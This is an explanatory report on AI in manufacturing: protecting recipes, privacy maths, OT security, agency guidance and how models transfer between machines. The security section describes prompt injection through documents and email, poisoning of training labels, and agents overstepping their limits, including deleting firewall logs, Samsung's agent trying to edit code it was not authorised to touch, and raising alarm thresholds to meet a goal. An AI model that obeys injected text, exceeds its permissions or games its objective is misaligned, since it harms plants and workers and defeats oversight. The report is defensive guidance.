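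Such hints would rarely reveal an exact grinding speed, but a determined attacker can learn more. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its ordinary answers carry some information about it. The researchers trained an attacking program that recovered complete US Social Security numbers, which have more digits than a grinding speed, from realistic agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

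Telling the model to keep recipes confidential is therefore not enough. The search software should check the employee's access rights before it retrieves documents, so that those the employee may not open never enter the context. This check has to run outside the model. TechRadar reports that the programming agent at Samsung tried to edit code it was not authorised to touch.

Access rights also have weaknesses. Operators on a shop floor often share one login, so the software can't tell who is asking. Old permissions may let a salesperson open the recipe folder, and nobody notices until an assistant quickly finds a recipe the salesperson would never have looked for. Fine-tuning removes access control altogether, because the model's weights mix everything it was trained on and access can't be restricted document by document. For that reason alone, a plant should keep confidential recipes out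 of the fine-tuning data and store them in documents that the software retrieves.

### Models on site, contracts and protected processors

A plant that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send prompts or pictures to a provider. SK Hynix does this with an in-house service based on open-source models. The plant needs to buy the hardware and can use only models whose weights it can obtain. It must also check that the software doesn't send usage reports to its supplier. A local model can still repeat memorised data or show documents to the wrong employee, and someone with access to the computer can copy its weights.

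If the plant uses an outside provider, it can demand a contract that forbids training on its data and requires the provider to delete the data as soon as the answer is ready. Business terms were already stricter than consumer terms at the time of the Samsung leaks. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI did not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer agreed, and by default kept the data for 30 days. An attacker who broke into the provider's systems during those 30 days could still have stolen the data.

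The plant usually cannot check whether the provider has deleted anything, and a court may order the provider to keep records. After a leak, the plant can claim damages if it can prove where the leak happened. The contract covers only the company's account. An employee who uses a private tool because the official one is too slow recreates the situation of March 2023. A good official tool may therefore protect secrets better than a ban.

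Confidential computing uses hardware to reduce how much the plant must trust the provider. The provider's processor keeps the plant's data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the provider's own administrators can't read. Before the plant sends anything, the processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The plant's software releases the key to the data only if this matches the expected program.

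The signed statement identifies the program but doesn't guarantee that the program is safe. If the approved program writes prompts to a log, the log will contain the recipe. The plant also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers with physical access to servers have broken several versions of this protection. Protecting the processor also doesn't stop an unauthorised employee from querying the model.

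### Differential privacy and a recipe in 5,000 records

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a calculation, which can be an average or a whole training run that produces a set of weights. The software adds random noise, so the same data can give different results, and the limit applies to how much one record can change the probabilities of those results.

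Let M be the calculation, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5. δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

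To train a model this way, the software caps each record's effect on every training step and adds noise. Someone who studies the finished weights then learns very little about any one needle, even if they know all the other records. This mathematical guarantee covers every attack on that record, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Transforming Remanufacturing Automation with Large Language Models* recommends this method and federated learning to avoid exposing raw industrial data.

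A recipe is hard to protect because many records share it. Suppose a plant has records of 5,000 needles, all ground at 3,000 revolutions a minute. To hide the speed, the software would have to produce similar results if all 5,000 records showed a different one. The factor e^ε applies once for each changed record, so for k records it becomes e^(kε), and the allowance grows as well. With ε = 0.1 and k = 5,000, the factor is e^500, or about 10^217. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a bound this loose does not guarantee that the speed stays hidden.

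A simple average shows that the speed can leak, although a loose bound alone does not prove that it will. Suppose the software publishes the average speed across 5,000 records and accepts values from 0 to 6,000 revolutions a minute. Changing one record can move the average by at most 6,000/5,000 = 1.2 revolutions a minute. The standard method for this case adds noise with a typical size of 1.2/ε. With ε = 1, the published figure is typically off by 1.2, so any reader learns the plant's speed to within about 0.04%, even though the privacy guarantee still holds for each needle.

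Protecting all 5,000 records together to the same degree would require ε = 0.0002. The typical noise would then be 6,000 revolutions a minute, as large as the whole range of accepted values, which would make the average useless.

A group of plants could instead treat all the data from one plant as a single record. If ten plants publish an average of their speeds with ε = 1, changing one plant's speed can move the average by 600, and the noise is typically about as large. With 1,000 plants, both figures would be 6, but that many plants are unlikely to be grinding the same needle.

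The method works better for personal data than for recipes. In a company with 5,000 workers, the software can treat everything about one worker as a single record and still publish useful averages, because nobody needs to know how fast any one person works. But a model often has to learn the facts about a recipe that the plant wants to hide in order to be useful.

### Whether the data should ever leave the plant

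The argument for keeping all production data in the plant is that a leak is permanent. Samsung gave as the reason for its 2023 ban that it could not retrieve or delete what staff had entered, and the same applies to any copy on someone else's computer. The plant can't inspect that computer, and one leaked recipe may cost more than the model would ever save. On this view, the plant should not take even a small risk on the basis of a provider's promise.

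The usual reply is that data in the plant aren't safe either. A manufacturer with 40 employees may have one person who looks after the computers, a server that nobody has updated for years and a password that everyone knows. A large provider has security staff on duty day and night and may well protect the recipe better, but it also attracts more capable attackers, because one break-in could expose the data of thousands of customers.

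A provider's better security reduces the risk of theft only if the manufacturer moves its data there and keeps no copy on its own, weaker server. Suppose the chance that someone steals a recipe in any year is 2% from the plant's server and 0.5% from the provider. A plant that moves the recipe to the provider reduces its risk from 2% to 0.5%. A plant that keeps the original and sends a copy with each question raises its risk to about 2.5%, because a thief can now steal the recipe from either place.

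A small firm that already stores its files with a cloud provider adds little risk by using a model from the same provider under the same terms. A firm with a well-guarded network and a valuable recipe has more reason to run its own model. Most firms don't need a single rule for all their data. According to Song, SK Hynix head Kwak No-jeong told staff in June 2026 that the company would introduce outside AI gradually, starting in areas unrelated to national core technologies.

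An injector plant could likewise send out questions about a sensor it bought from a catalogue and keep its grinding recipes on site. This works only if staff recognise a secret when they handle one. The Samsung employee with the faulty download program may have been thinking only about fixing the bug, not about whether the code was secret.

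## What changes in plant security when a model is connected

An injector plant can keep its grinding recipes from an outside provider by storing them on site. It still has to protect the grinding machine, because a connection that sends readings to a model may also let in false data and commands.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, and it fails when a recipe leaks. Integrity means that nobody can change data, programs or commands without permission. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it.

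An intruder who copies the diameter readings at the grinding station may learn a secret, but the needles are still good. Adding 0.01 millimetres to every reading does more damage. Because the PLC stops the wheel at the target reading, every needle comes out 0.01 millimetres too thin, while the records show the right diameter. If the readings stop arriving, the station stops, and so do later stations once they run out of parts. On a press, a false signal that the guard door is closed could cause someone to lose a hand.

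In operational technology (OT), integrity and availability rank above confidentiality because their failure can immediately affect machines and the people beside them. This ranking also influences which protections make sense. Many office computers lock after several wrong passwords, but locking an operator's panel while a machine is jamming may be more dangerous than the intrusion it prevents.

Some firms have reason to rank the aims differently. A plant that makes one needle every ten seconds loses 2,880 needles in an eight-hour stoppage. It can make those up with extra shifts, but it can't take back a leaked recipe. A leak can also make later sabotage easier. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams are highly valuable to attackers and stay valuable for a long time.

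### What a connected model adds

A maintenance assistant on the company network needs past measurements from the plant's historian database, which is on the OT network. Letting the assistant query the historian whenever someone asks a question is the easiest solution, but it gives anyone who takes over the assistant a route into the OT network. A plant can also acquire such a route without noticing. CISA points out that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection.

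Text can also misdirect the assistant. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a supplier's manual, a repair ticket or a web page as if it were an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA and four others, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Specially altered pictures can likewise make a model misclassify what they show, but an inspection camera is harder to attack than an inbox because the attacker needs access to the parts, the camera or the stored pictures.

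An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training pictures show a certain kind of crack, and someone relabels them as good. The model may learn to pass parts with that crack, and because the crack is rare, overall accuracy would hardly change. CISA advises plants to keep refining their models with new data. This is sensible when tools and materials change, but each round of training gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data.

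Two other problems can occur without an attacker. A provider's service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and a station that needs an answer for every part stops whenever the service does. A supplier may also replace the model in its own data centre overnight, without the tests and planned outage that usually come with a change to OT equipment. The station may then reject parts that it would have passed the day before.

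### Reading, proposing and writing

The damage a misdirected model can do depends mostly on what it is allowed to do. A hidden instruction in a supplier's document could, for example, make the model recommend grinding a certain steel at 3,600 revolutions a minute instead of the plant's usual 3,000.

| | Assistant that only reads | Agent that proposes settings | Agent that writes settings |
|---|---|---|---|
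| What happens | A technician asks for the speed and gets 3,600 | An engineer sees 3,600 on a form with an approval button | The agent sends 3,600 to the machine |
| Who or what can stop it | The technician, by checking the recipe | The engineer, by refusing | A limit in the PLC |
| If the model's service fails | Staff look up the speed themselves | The old setting stays | The result depends on what engineers programmed for this case |

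A PLC that rejects any speed above 3,200 would block the 3,600 in all three cases, no matter who or what sent it. It would accept 3,150, which might still spoil the needles, so such limits protect the machine better than the product.

An agent that proposes settings can be riskier than an assistant that only reads, even though a person makes the change in both cases. Pressing a button to approve a change takes less thought than typing in a number, and an engineer who has approved 200 sensible proposals may not look closely at the next one. The plant can measure this by inserting a few wrong proposals, with the machine protected from them, and counting how many the engineers reject.

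The model's account and network connection must enforce read-only access, because instructing the model not to change anything is not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an invented case in which an agent that installs security patches has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An assistant that can't write to any machine could still send out secrets if it can send email.

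The same guidance recommends giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the grinding station, the agent that reads suppliers' documents would have no access to the machine. A second agent would have access but would accept only a number for the speed from the first. A hidden instruction could still distort the speed, but it couldn't make the second agent switch off an alarm.

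### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published their guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025. They wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but most of it applies equally to a factory. It is voluntary and has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its output and to work without it.
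2. Consider whether AI suits the job at all, or whether a simpler, established technology would do, and settle how to protect the data and what to require of suppliers.
3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities and trials on separate equipment before the system goes into production.
4. Build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

The agencies advise keeping language models out of safety decisions because their answers may be unreliable or invented. The agencies do not object to language models elsewhere in the plant, and they mention uses such as scheduling maintenance.

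For data, they prefer that the OT network push out the readings the AI system needs, and that the AI system have no permanent way in. They recommend one-way transfer where data go to the company network. A one-way gateway can enforce this physically, with a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. This suits an assistant or a model that predicts wear, but it rules out an agent that writes settings from the company network, unless the plant opens a second connection in the other direction.

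People remain responsible for safety under the guidance. The agencies urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They want plants to limit such control when no person is involved and to add points where someone must step in. Operators should be able to check the AI against an independent source, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity so an investigator can tell them from a person's.

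The plant should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before staff return to ordinary automation or manual work. Manual work may be hard to sustain for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. An inspection station may be easier to replace than a control room, especially if the plant keeps the old station ready. But the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need when it fails.

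The agencies tell buyers what to demand from suppliers, preferably in the contract, but their guidance creates no new legal duties for suppliers. A supplier should explain where a product contains AI, list the product's software components and say where the model runs. It should also state how it uses customers' data and warn them if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. Buyers should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection and whether they can switch the AI off themselves. A car maker can probably insist on all this, but a workshop with 40 employees may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

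### What a factory can carry out and what it can't verify

Most of these measures are ordinary engineering, and a factory can test many of them itself. Others depend on facts about the model or the supplier that the factory can't observe.

| Aim | What the factory can do | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow only outwards | Install a one-way gateway and try to connect inwards | That no device has another connection, such as a supplier's hidden modem |
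| Working fallback | Run a shift with the model switched off | That staff will still have the skills in five years |
| Effective human approval | Insert wrong proposals and count the refusals | That staff will be as attentive in a real emergency |
| Sound training data | Control who can label pictures, and retest each new version on a fixed set of parts | What data went into a supplier's pretrained model |
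| Resistance to prompt injection | Try known attacks and restrict the agent's permissions | That an attack nobody has tried will fail |
| Proper use of the plant's data | Put limits in the contract and restrict what leaves the plant | What the supplier does with the data it receives |
| Traceable decisions | Log inputs, outputs and the model's version, if the supplier reveals it | Why the model gave a particular answer |

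The agencies acknowledge some of these gaps. CISA calls it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology, and says international technical standards for AI mostly address office systems. The Australian Signals Directorate says controls on an agent's input can only partly reduce many common risks. A plant would therefore be wise to assume that someone will eventually misdirect its model, and to grant the model only permissions whose misuse the plant could tolerate.

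### Stricter advice on agents in 2026

CISA (2026) announced the guidance on agents on 1 May. It covers office IT and refers readers to the December document for AI governance in OT. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is stricter than the December document, which leaves room for AI that controls equipment under human supervision. An agent that writes grinding speeds to a machine would be hard to describe as low-risk, so a plant that followed both documents would probably let agents only propose settings.

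The May guidance also recommends checking an agent's permissions at each action instead of only once at the start, and forbidding agents to change their own permissions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high". On 11 August, after an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on low-risk tasks and human approval. It warned that an agent may find a shortcut that technically meets its goal but isn't what the user wanted. For example, a factory agent told to reduce alarms might raise the alarm thresholds.

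### Attackers who use AI

Attackers who use AI to break into controllers threaten every plant, whereas prompt injection and poisoning threaten only plants that use a model. The following incidents and tests from 2026 involve the first threat, so they don't show how often attackers succeed in misdirecting a factory's own model.

In January, unidentified attackers broke into the network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* places the attack in a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. According to *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the attackers used Anthropic's model Claude. Although it was given no background on industrial systems, Claude recognised one server's interface as a gateway towards the utility's operational technology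 (OT). It researched the manufacturer's documentation, generated lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but every attempt failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attackers had entered the OT network.

Attackers have also targeted factory controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), a warning that five US agencies issued on 19 August, describes attackers using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory, and critical manufacturing is among the sectors the attackers targeted most. The agencies think the attackers are probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. The targeted PLCs include safety controllers. This matters for any plant that relies on a separate safety function to limit what an AI-controlled robot can do, because that function protects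 people only if an attacker can't alter it too.

The recommended defences are ordinary: finding every PLC, installing security updates, setting passwords, watching for unusual connections and keeping the controllers off the internet. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), the security specialist Brian Proctor stresses that many owners don't know their PLCs are exposed because an outside vendor set up the connection. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports similar weaknesses at US water systems that attackers reached in 2026, where many of the affected devices should not have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems.

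Two laboratory tests give some idea of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities. The security company Forescout already had a working attack on one PLC and used Claude to adapt it to a different PLC model. According to *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026), this succeeded at that cost and in that time, but with a great deal of help from the researchers. A later attack program that the AI wrote accidentally destroyed the device, so an intruder who only wanted to spy on a plant could shut down part of it.

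The other test, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, suggests that human help may matter less than it did. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The laboratory was not a working plant, and the time excludes the first breach. But the models adapted when something blocked them, so the failed logins in Monterrey are weak evidence that a password would stop a newer model.

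Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than the work would otherwise have taken. A factory could look for its own weaknesses in this way, provided it runs the tests on a simulation or spare equipment. Forescout's loss of a PLC shows the risk of running them on the line.

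On 30 November CISA issued an alert about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports the agency's finding that these tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations at once, without changing the techniques they use or the weaknesses they exploit. Speed is a particular problem for OT, because a plant that has to wait weeks for an outage can't install every security update immediately. In the meantime, closing unnecessary routes to the controllers protects them even from weaknesses that nobody has fixed. A model that needs permanent access to the OT network reopens one of those routes.

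## Whether a model works on another machine or in another plant

A model may do badly in a plant even if its supplier reports high accuracy, because the supplier usually measured that accuracy somewhere else. A reported accuracy of 99% may come from tests on the machine that supplied the training data, on the same machine at another speed, or on a different machine, and a model can pass one of these tests but fail another.

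### Four kinds of transfer

A bearing lets a shaft turn smoothly. A common type has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still, and balls that roll between them. If one of the rings has a pit, the balls strike it as they pass, and a vibration sensor on the housing registers the blows. For a simple ball bearing, the number of blows per second is

pit in the outer ring: (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D)

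pit in the inner ring: (n/2) × f × (1 + d/D)

where n is the number of balls, f the shaft's turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, and D the diameter of the circle along which the balls' centres travel. With nine balls, d/D = 0.2 and 1,500 turns a minute, a pit in the outer ring causes 90 blows a second.

A model trained on this bearing at this speed could fail after any of four changes:

- A new operating condition. At 1,000 turns a minute, a pit in the inner ring causes 90 blows a second, so the model may blame the outer ring.
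- Another machine of the same type. If its bearing has eight balls and d/D = 0.25, the outer-ring pit causes 75 blows a second instead of 90. The sensor may also sit further away.
- A new product or fault. A harder steel puts more load on the bearing and changes its healthy vibration. A lack of grease causes no regular blows, so a model trained on pits may not recognise it.
- Drift on the same line. The grease ages and the sensor works loose, so the readings change over months although nobody has altered the machine.

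When a model is tested on the same machine at a new speed, the bearing, sensor and housing stay the same. A model that has merely memorised their peculiarities can therefore do well, but it cannot rely on them on another machine. Good results on another machine are no evidence that the model will recognise a fault missing from the training data or stay accurate on next year's readings.

### AUROC and AUPRC

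Studies of machine monitoring often report AUROC and AUPRC. Both assess the scores a model gives to readings, before anyone sets an alarm threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen faulty reading higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare faults are, so a model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms.

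False alarms lower a model's AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of faults the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of readings that are faulty.

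Suppose 10 of 1,000 readings are faulty, and a model scores 50 healthy readings above all the faulty ones and the other 940 below them. Its AUROC is 940/990, or about 0.95. But a plant that checked the highest-scoring readings first would get 50 false alarms before it caught a fault, and the AUPRC is only about 0.10.

### The same bearing and a different one

In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured how much better a model performs on bearings that were also in its training data. They trained a small neural network and changed only the test data. On bearings from Case Western Reserve University, its AUROC was 1.00 when it was tested on the training bearings under different loads. It fell to 0.63 on other bearings, though their pits also differed in size. On a dataset from Paderborn University in Germany, the network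 scored 0.87 on the training bearings under a new condition and 0.54, little better than guessing, on other bearings.

This makes many published results hard to trust. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults, most of which reported accuracies above 98%. In 17 of them, data from the same bearing could appear in both training and testing, and the remaining paper did not explain how it split its data.

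More training data from the same source may not make a model more accurate on new equipment. When Vieira and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant but drew it from more bearings, scores on unseen bearings rose. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) reports that models trained on 80% of the data from one milling machine predicted wear on an unseen machine less accurately than models trained on 40%.

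### Frozen pretrained models against small local ones

In August, Wen and Chen (2026) compared three pretrained models with small models in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*. They left the pretrained models' parameters unchanged and fitted the small models to data from the equipment they would monitor.

One test used 100 simulated jet engines, each with 21 sensors and run until it failed. A stretch of readings counted as high-risk if it ended within an engine's last 30 operating cycles. The best small model, TCN-AE, compresses a stretch of readings, rebuilds it, and uses the rebuilding error as its score. It trains only on normal stretches, so it rebuilds stretches from a worn engine badly. Wen and Chen fitted it to 512 normal stretches from 80 engines and tested it on the other 20. They then rotated the groups until they had tested every engine. The pretrained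 model MOMENT rebuilt the same stretches without any fitting.

| Test | Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engines | TCN-AE, fitted | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Simulated engines | Isolation Forest, fitted | 0.952 | 0.887 |
| Simulated engines | MOMENT, frozen | 0.731 | 0.308 |
| Pump sounds | One-class SVM, fitted | 0.694 | 0.728 |
| Pump sounds | MOMENT, frozen | 0.550 | 0.589 |
| Building electricity | LightGBM, fitted | 0.704 | 0.164 |
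| Building electricity | TimesFM 2.5, frozen | 0.724 | 0.158 |
| Building electricity | Chronos-T5, frozen | 0.722 | 0.146 |

About 17% of the engine stretches were high-risk, so guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.17. MOMENT scored 0.308, which is not far above that. With an alarm threshold based on the training data, TCN-AE caught 82% of the high-risk stretches and MOMENT caught 8%. The ranking stayed the same when Wen and Chen changed the 30-cycle limit to 15, 20 or 40. Isolation Forest, a much older method that looks for readings easily separated from the rest, did almost as well as TCN-AE.

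The fitted model again performed best on the pump recordings, half of which came from faulty pumps, but its AUROC of 0.69 would be too low for most plants.

The pretrained models did best on hourly electricity readings from 12 building meters. TimesFM had the lowest forecasting error of all the models. These data contain no labelled faults, so Wen and Chen inserted artificial disturbances to test detection. The pretrained forecasters had a slightly higher AUROC than the fitted models, but LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had the highest AUPRC. Accurate forecasts are useful for planning energy use, but here they hardly improved detection of the disturbances.

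MOMENT also needed far more computing time and memory than TCN-AE. On the same graphics processor, MOMENT took 13.4 milliseconds to process one stretch, and TCN-AE took 0.29. For 16 stretches at once, MOMENT took 50 milliseconds and used up to 691 megabytes of memory, while TCN-AE took 0.27 milliseconds and used up to 2.6 megabytes. These times exclude loading the models and preparing the data. MOMENT's file is 138 megabytes and TCN-AE's is 14 kilobytes. Even at 50 milliseconds, MOMENT is fast enough to monitor slow wear, though a small controller may not have enough memory to run it.

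The study covers only small pretrained models, and fine-tuning might have improved them considerably. The simulation also made the task easier for the small model, because every engine had the same sensors in the same places. In a real plant, the next machine would probably differ more from earlier ones than the 20 unseen engines did.

A frozen forecaster can also stop detecting a disturbance that persists. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested TimesFM, which forecasts the next readings from the last 100, on data from a water-treatment plant. When a disturbance began, the forecast was wrong and the error jumped. Once the disturbance filled all 100 readings, TimesFM forecast it as well as normal operation, and the error fell almost to zero. In the same way, a forecaster could stop flagging a bearing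 that has started to hum steadily.

Uray and colleagues also fed TimesFM's internal representations to a separate detector, which reached an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.83 for a simple statistical method with a fixed description of normal operation. They note that another team got good results with Chronos on many datasets, so the choice of model or detector may explain part of the failure. Uray and colleagues suggest using such forecasters to mark when a machine's behaviour changes.

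### A foundation model for bearings

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained a model specifically for machine faults. It builds on a language model with 3 billion parameters and receives the vibration signal, images of its frequencies, and a description of the bearing's geometry, speed and load. The model can take the speed into account, which should help with the problem of the 90 blows. They tested it in November on ten public collections of bearing data.

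| Test | Accuracy in naming the fault |
|---|---|
| Random samples from all ten collections | 99.4% |
| Unseen operating conditions, 26 tests | 54% to 100% |
| Unseen machines, no examples | 20% to 63% |
| Unseen machines, three examples per fault and condition | 47% to 88% |
| Unseen machines, five examples per fault and condition | 57% to 100% |

The 99.4% comes from a random split, so the same bearings could appear in both training and testing. Under unseen conditions, accuracy exceeded 80% in 17 of the 26 tests. Zou and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how far the test conditions were from the training conditions, since high speeds can make parts of a machine resonate and change the whole pattern of vibration. In one dataset, accuracy was 88% at 20 revolutions per second but 63% at 65.

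Their figures fit this explanation only in part. In the collection from Xi'an Jiaotong University, the middle of three speeds gave the worst result of all, 54%, while the highest gave 97%. Each condition there used different bearings, so differences between bearings may have mattered more than speed.

Further training did not reliably help either. When Zou and colleagues trained the model on the other conditions from the same collection, accuracy rose in nine tests, fell in nine and stayed the same in eight. In one test at heavy load, it fell from 54% to 39%. A plant that fine-tunes a model on data from ordinary loads may therefore make it less accurate at extreme loads.

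Accuracy on unseen machines was below 50% for nine of the ten collections. The model still classified bearings correctly as healthy or faulty 73% of the time on average, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign of general knowledge about machine health. But about 71% of the samples in their combined test set were faulty, so a program that always answered "faulty" might do nearly as well.

Accuracy on the Xi'an bearings rose from 20% to 96% when the model was given five labelled examples per fault and condition, from at most three conditions. However, the examples and the remaining test data came from the same machines, so the model may partly have learned to recognise individual bearings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *YOTOnet*, are more hopeful about using no examples. They argue that one round of training can be enough. Their model beat other methods in 30 tests between bearing collections,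 but it could still be too inaccurate for a plant.

All ten collections include a vibration signal, but two machine tools may not have the same sensors. In *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*, Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (2026) trained a forecasting model on a machine with 17 sensor channels and moved it to one that shared only 10 of them. The model could ignore the missing channels, but its forecasts were barely better than always predicting the new machine's average. Rescaling each stretch of readings by its own average and spread reduced the error but made the model's uncertainty estimates unreliable.

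### Fine-tuning on a few motor faults

Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Motor Condition Monitoring with Time Series Foundation Models*, describe a way to choose a pretrained model before fine-tuning that takes little computation. They ran a few labelled samples through each candidate and calculated how well a simple formula could predict the labels from the model's internal numbers. This score, called LogME, was 0.88 for the model Mantis and 0.63 for MOMENT.

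The data came from three electric motors with short circuits of varying severity in their windings. With 1% of the training data, or about 45 samples per fault class, a standard classifier was 40% accurate using the raw signals, 41% using MOMENT's internal numbers and 84% using Mantis's. With 5% of the data, the figures were 53%, 54% and 91%. Fine-tuning Mantis on 1% of the data gave 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning also improved MOMENT, which reached nearly twice the accuracy of conventional networks trained on the same 1%.

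The choice of pretrained model mattered more than its size. Mantis has 8 million parameters and can be fine-tuned on an ordinary processor, while the versions of MOMENT that Li and colleagues compared have 35 million to 341 million. The result also suggests that Wen and Chen's test of a frozen MOMENT may have understated what a fine-tuned model can do.

Li and colleagues cut the recordings into short segments and divided them at random between training and testing, so the model was tested on motors it had already seen. Nearly every fault class came from a single recording, so a model could score well by recognising the recording rather than the fault. Their work is good evidence that pretraining can reduce the labelled data needed for a familiar motor, but it provides almost no evidence about performance on a new one.

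### New products and gradual drift

A detector trained on good parts can flag new kinds of fault, but it may also flag every part of a new design. According to *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025), even a new coating or texture can shift the data enough to affect detection. Engineers can add a new fault to Zou and colleagues' model by describing it in words, but the tests covered only kinds of fault that were in the training data.

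Researchers have mostly tested inspection models on abrupt changes of product, such as a switch from bottles to cables. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) argues that a real line usually makes the same product while its tools, lighting and materials slowly change. *SPARC* (2026) recalibrates a detector with a few pictures from the incoming batch. Recalibration clearly helped on two datasets with changed lighting or viewpoints, but had small and mixed effects on two others without such changes. A plant would therefore benefit from checking whether conditions have changed before it recalibrates.

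*Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in the share of parts that the model rejects, since yarn lots and dye batches alter what a normal carpet looks like. If a model normally rejects 1% of parts, a batch of 10,000 should have about 100 rejects. Chance alone will rarely take the number above 120, so a batch with 150 deserves a closer look. The count doesn't show whether the parts, the camera or the lighting changed, and it stays the same if the model passes a new kind of defect.

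The cause matters because retraining can make things worse. If the bearing sensor has worked loose, its readings are weaker, and a model retrained on them learns that weak vibration is normal. When a technician tightens the sensor, every healthy bearing may set off an alarm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such corrupted data from real drift, in which the relation between the readings and the right answer has changed. Software that only tracks a model's errors may not be able to distinguish the two.

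### When to retrain

Many firms retrain their models on a fixed schedule. The alternative is to retrain when monitoring software detects a change, known as drift. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy of retraining only if the software has detected drift, enough recent labels are available and the model has measurably worsened. If drift is likely but the other conditions don't hold, the system alerts a person. A retrained model first goes through a two-stage trial, and the old model is restored if the new one does worse.

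They compared this policy with six others on 13 streams of data, and none did best on all of them. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, frequent retraining did best, and the trial stage usually made the overall result worse. At higher retraining penalties, the cautious policy beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every detected change and doing nothing, but only on four streams and within a limited range of penalties. On the stream designed to imitate corrupted data, the policy returned to the old model as intended but did worse than policies that just retrained.

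Retraining is usually relatively expensive in factories, because the model has to pass its tests again, including the one with 300 defective parts that shows an escape rate below 1%. After learning to detect this month's scratches, it may be worse at detecting the kind of cracks that appeared last year. Factories can use old rejects in these tests, as long as nobody uses them for training.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a 2025 draft of European rules for medicine factories, from an international group of medicines inspectorates. It requires a plant to assess whether a model needs retesting after any change to the model, the process or the objects the model examines. A plant that decides against a retest has to justify that decision. Physical objects used in the final test should not have been used in training, a precaution that Vieira and colleagues also recommend for bearings. The draft also rules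 out models that keep learning during critical use.

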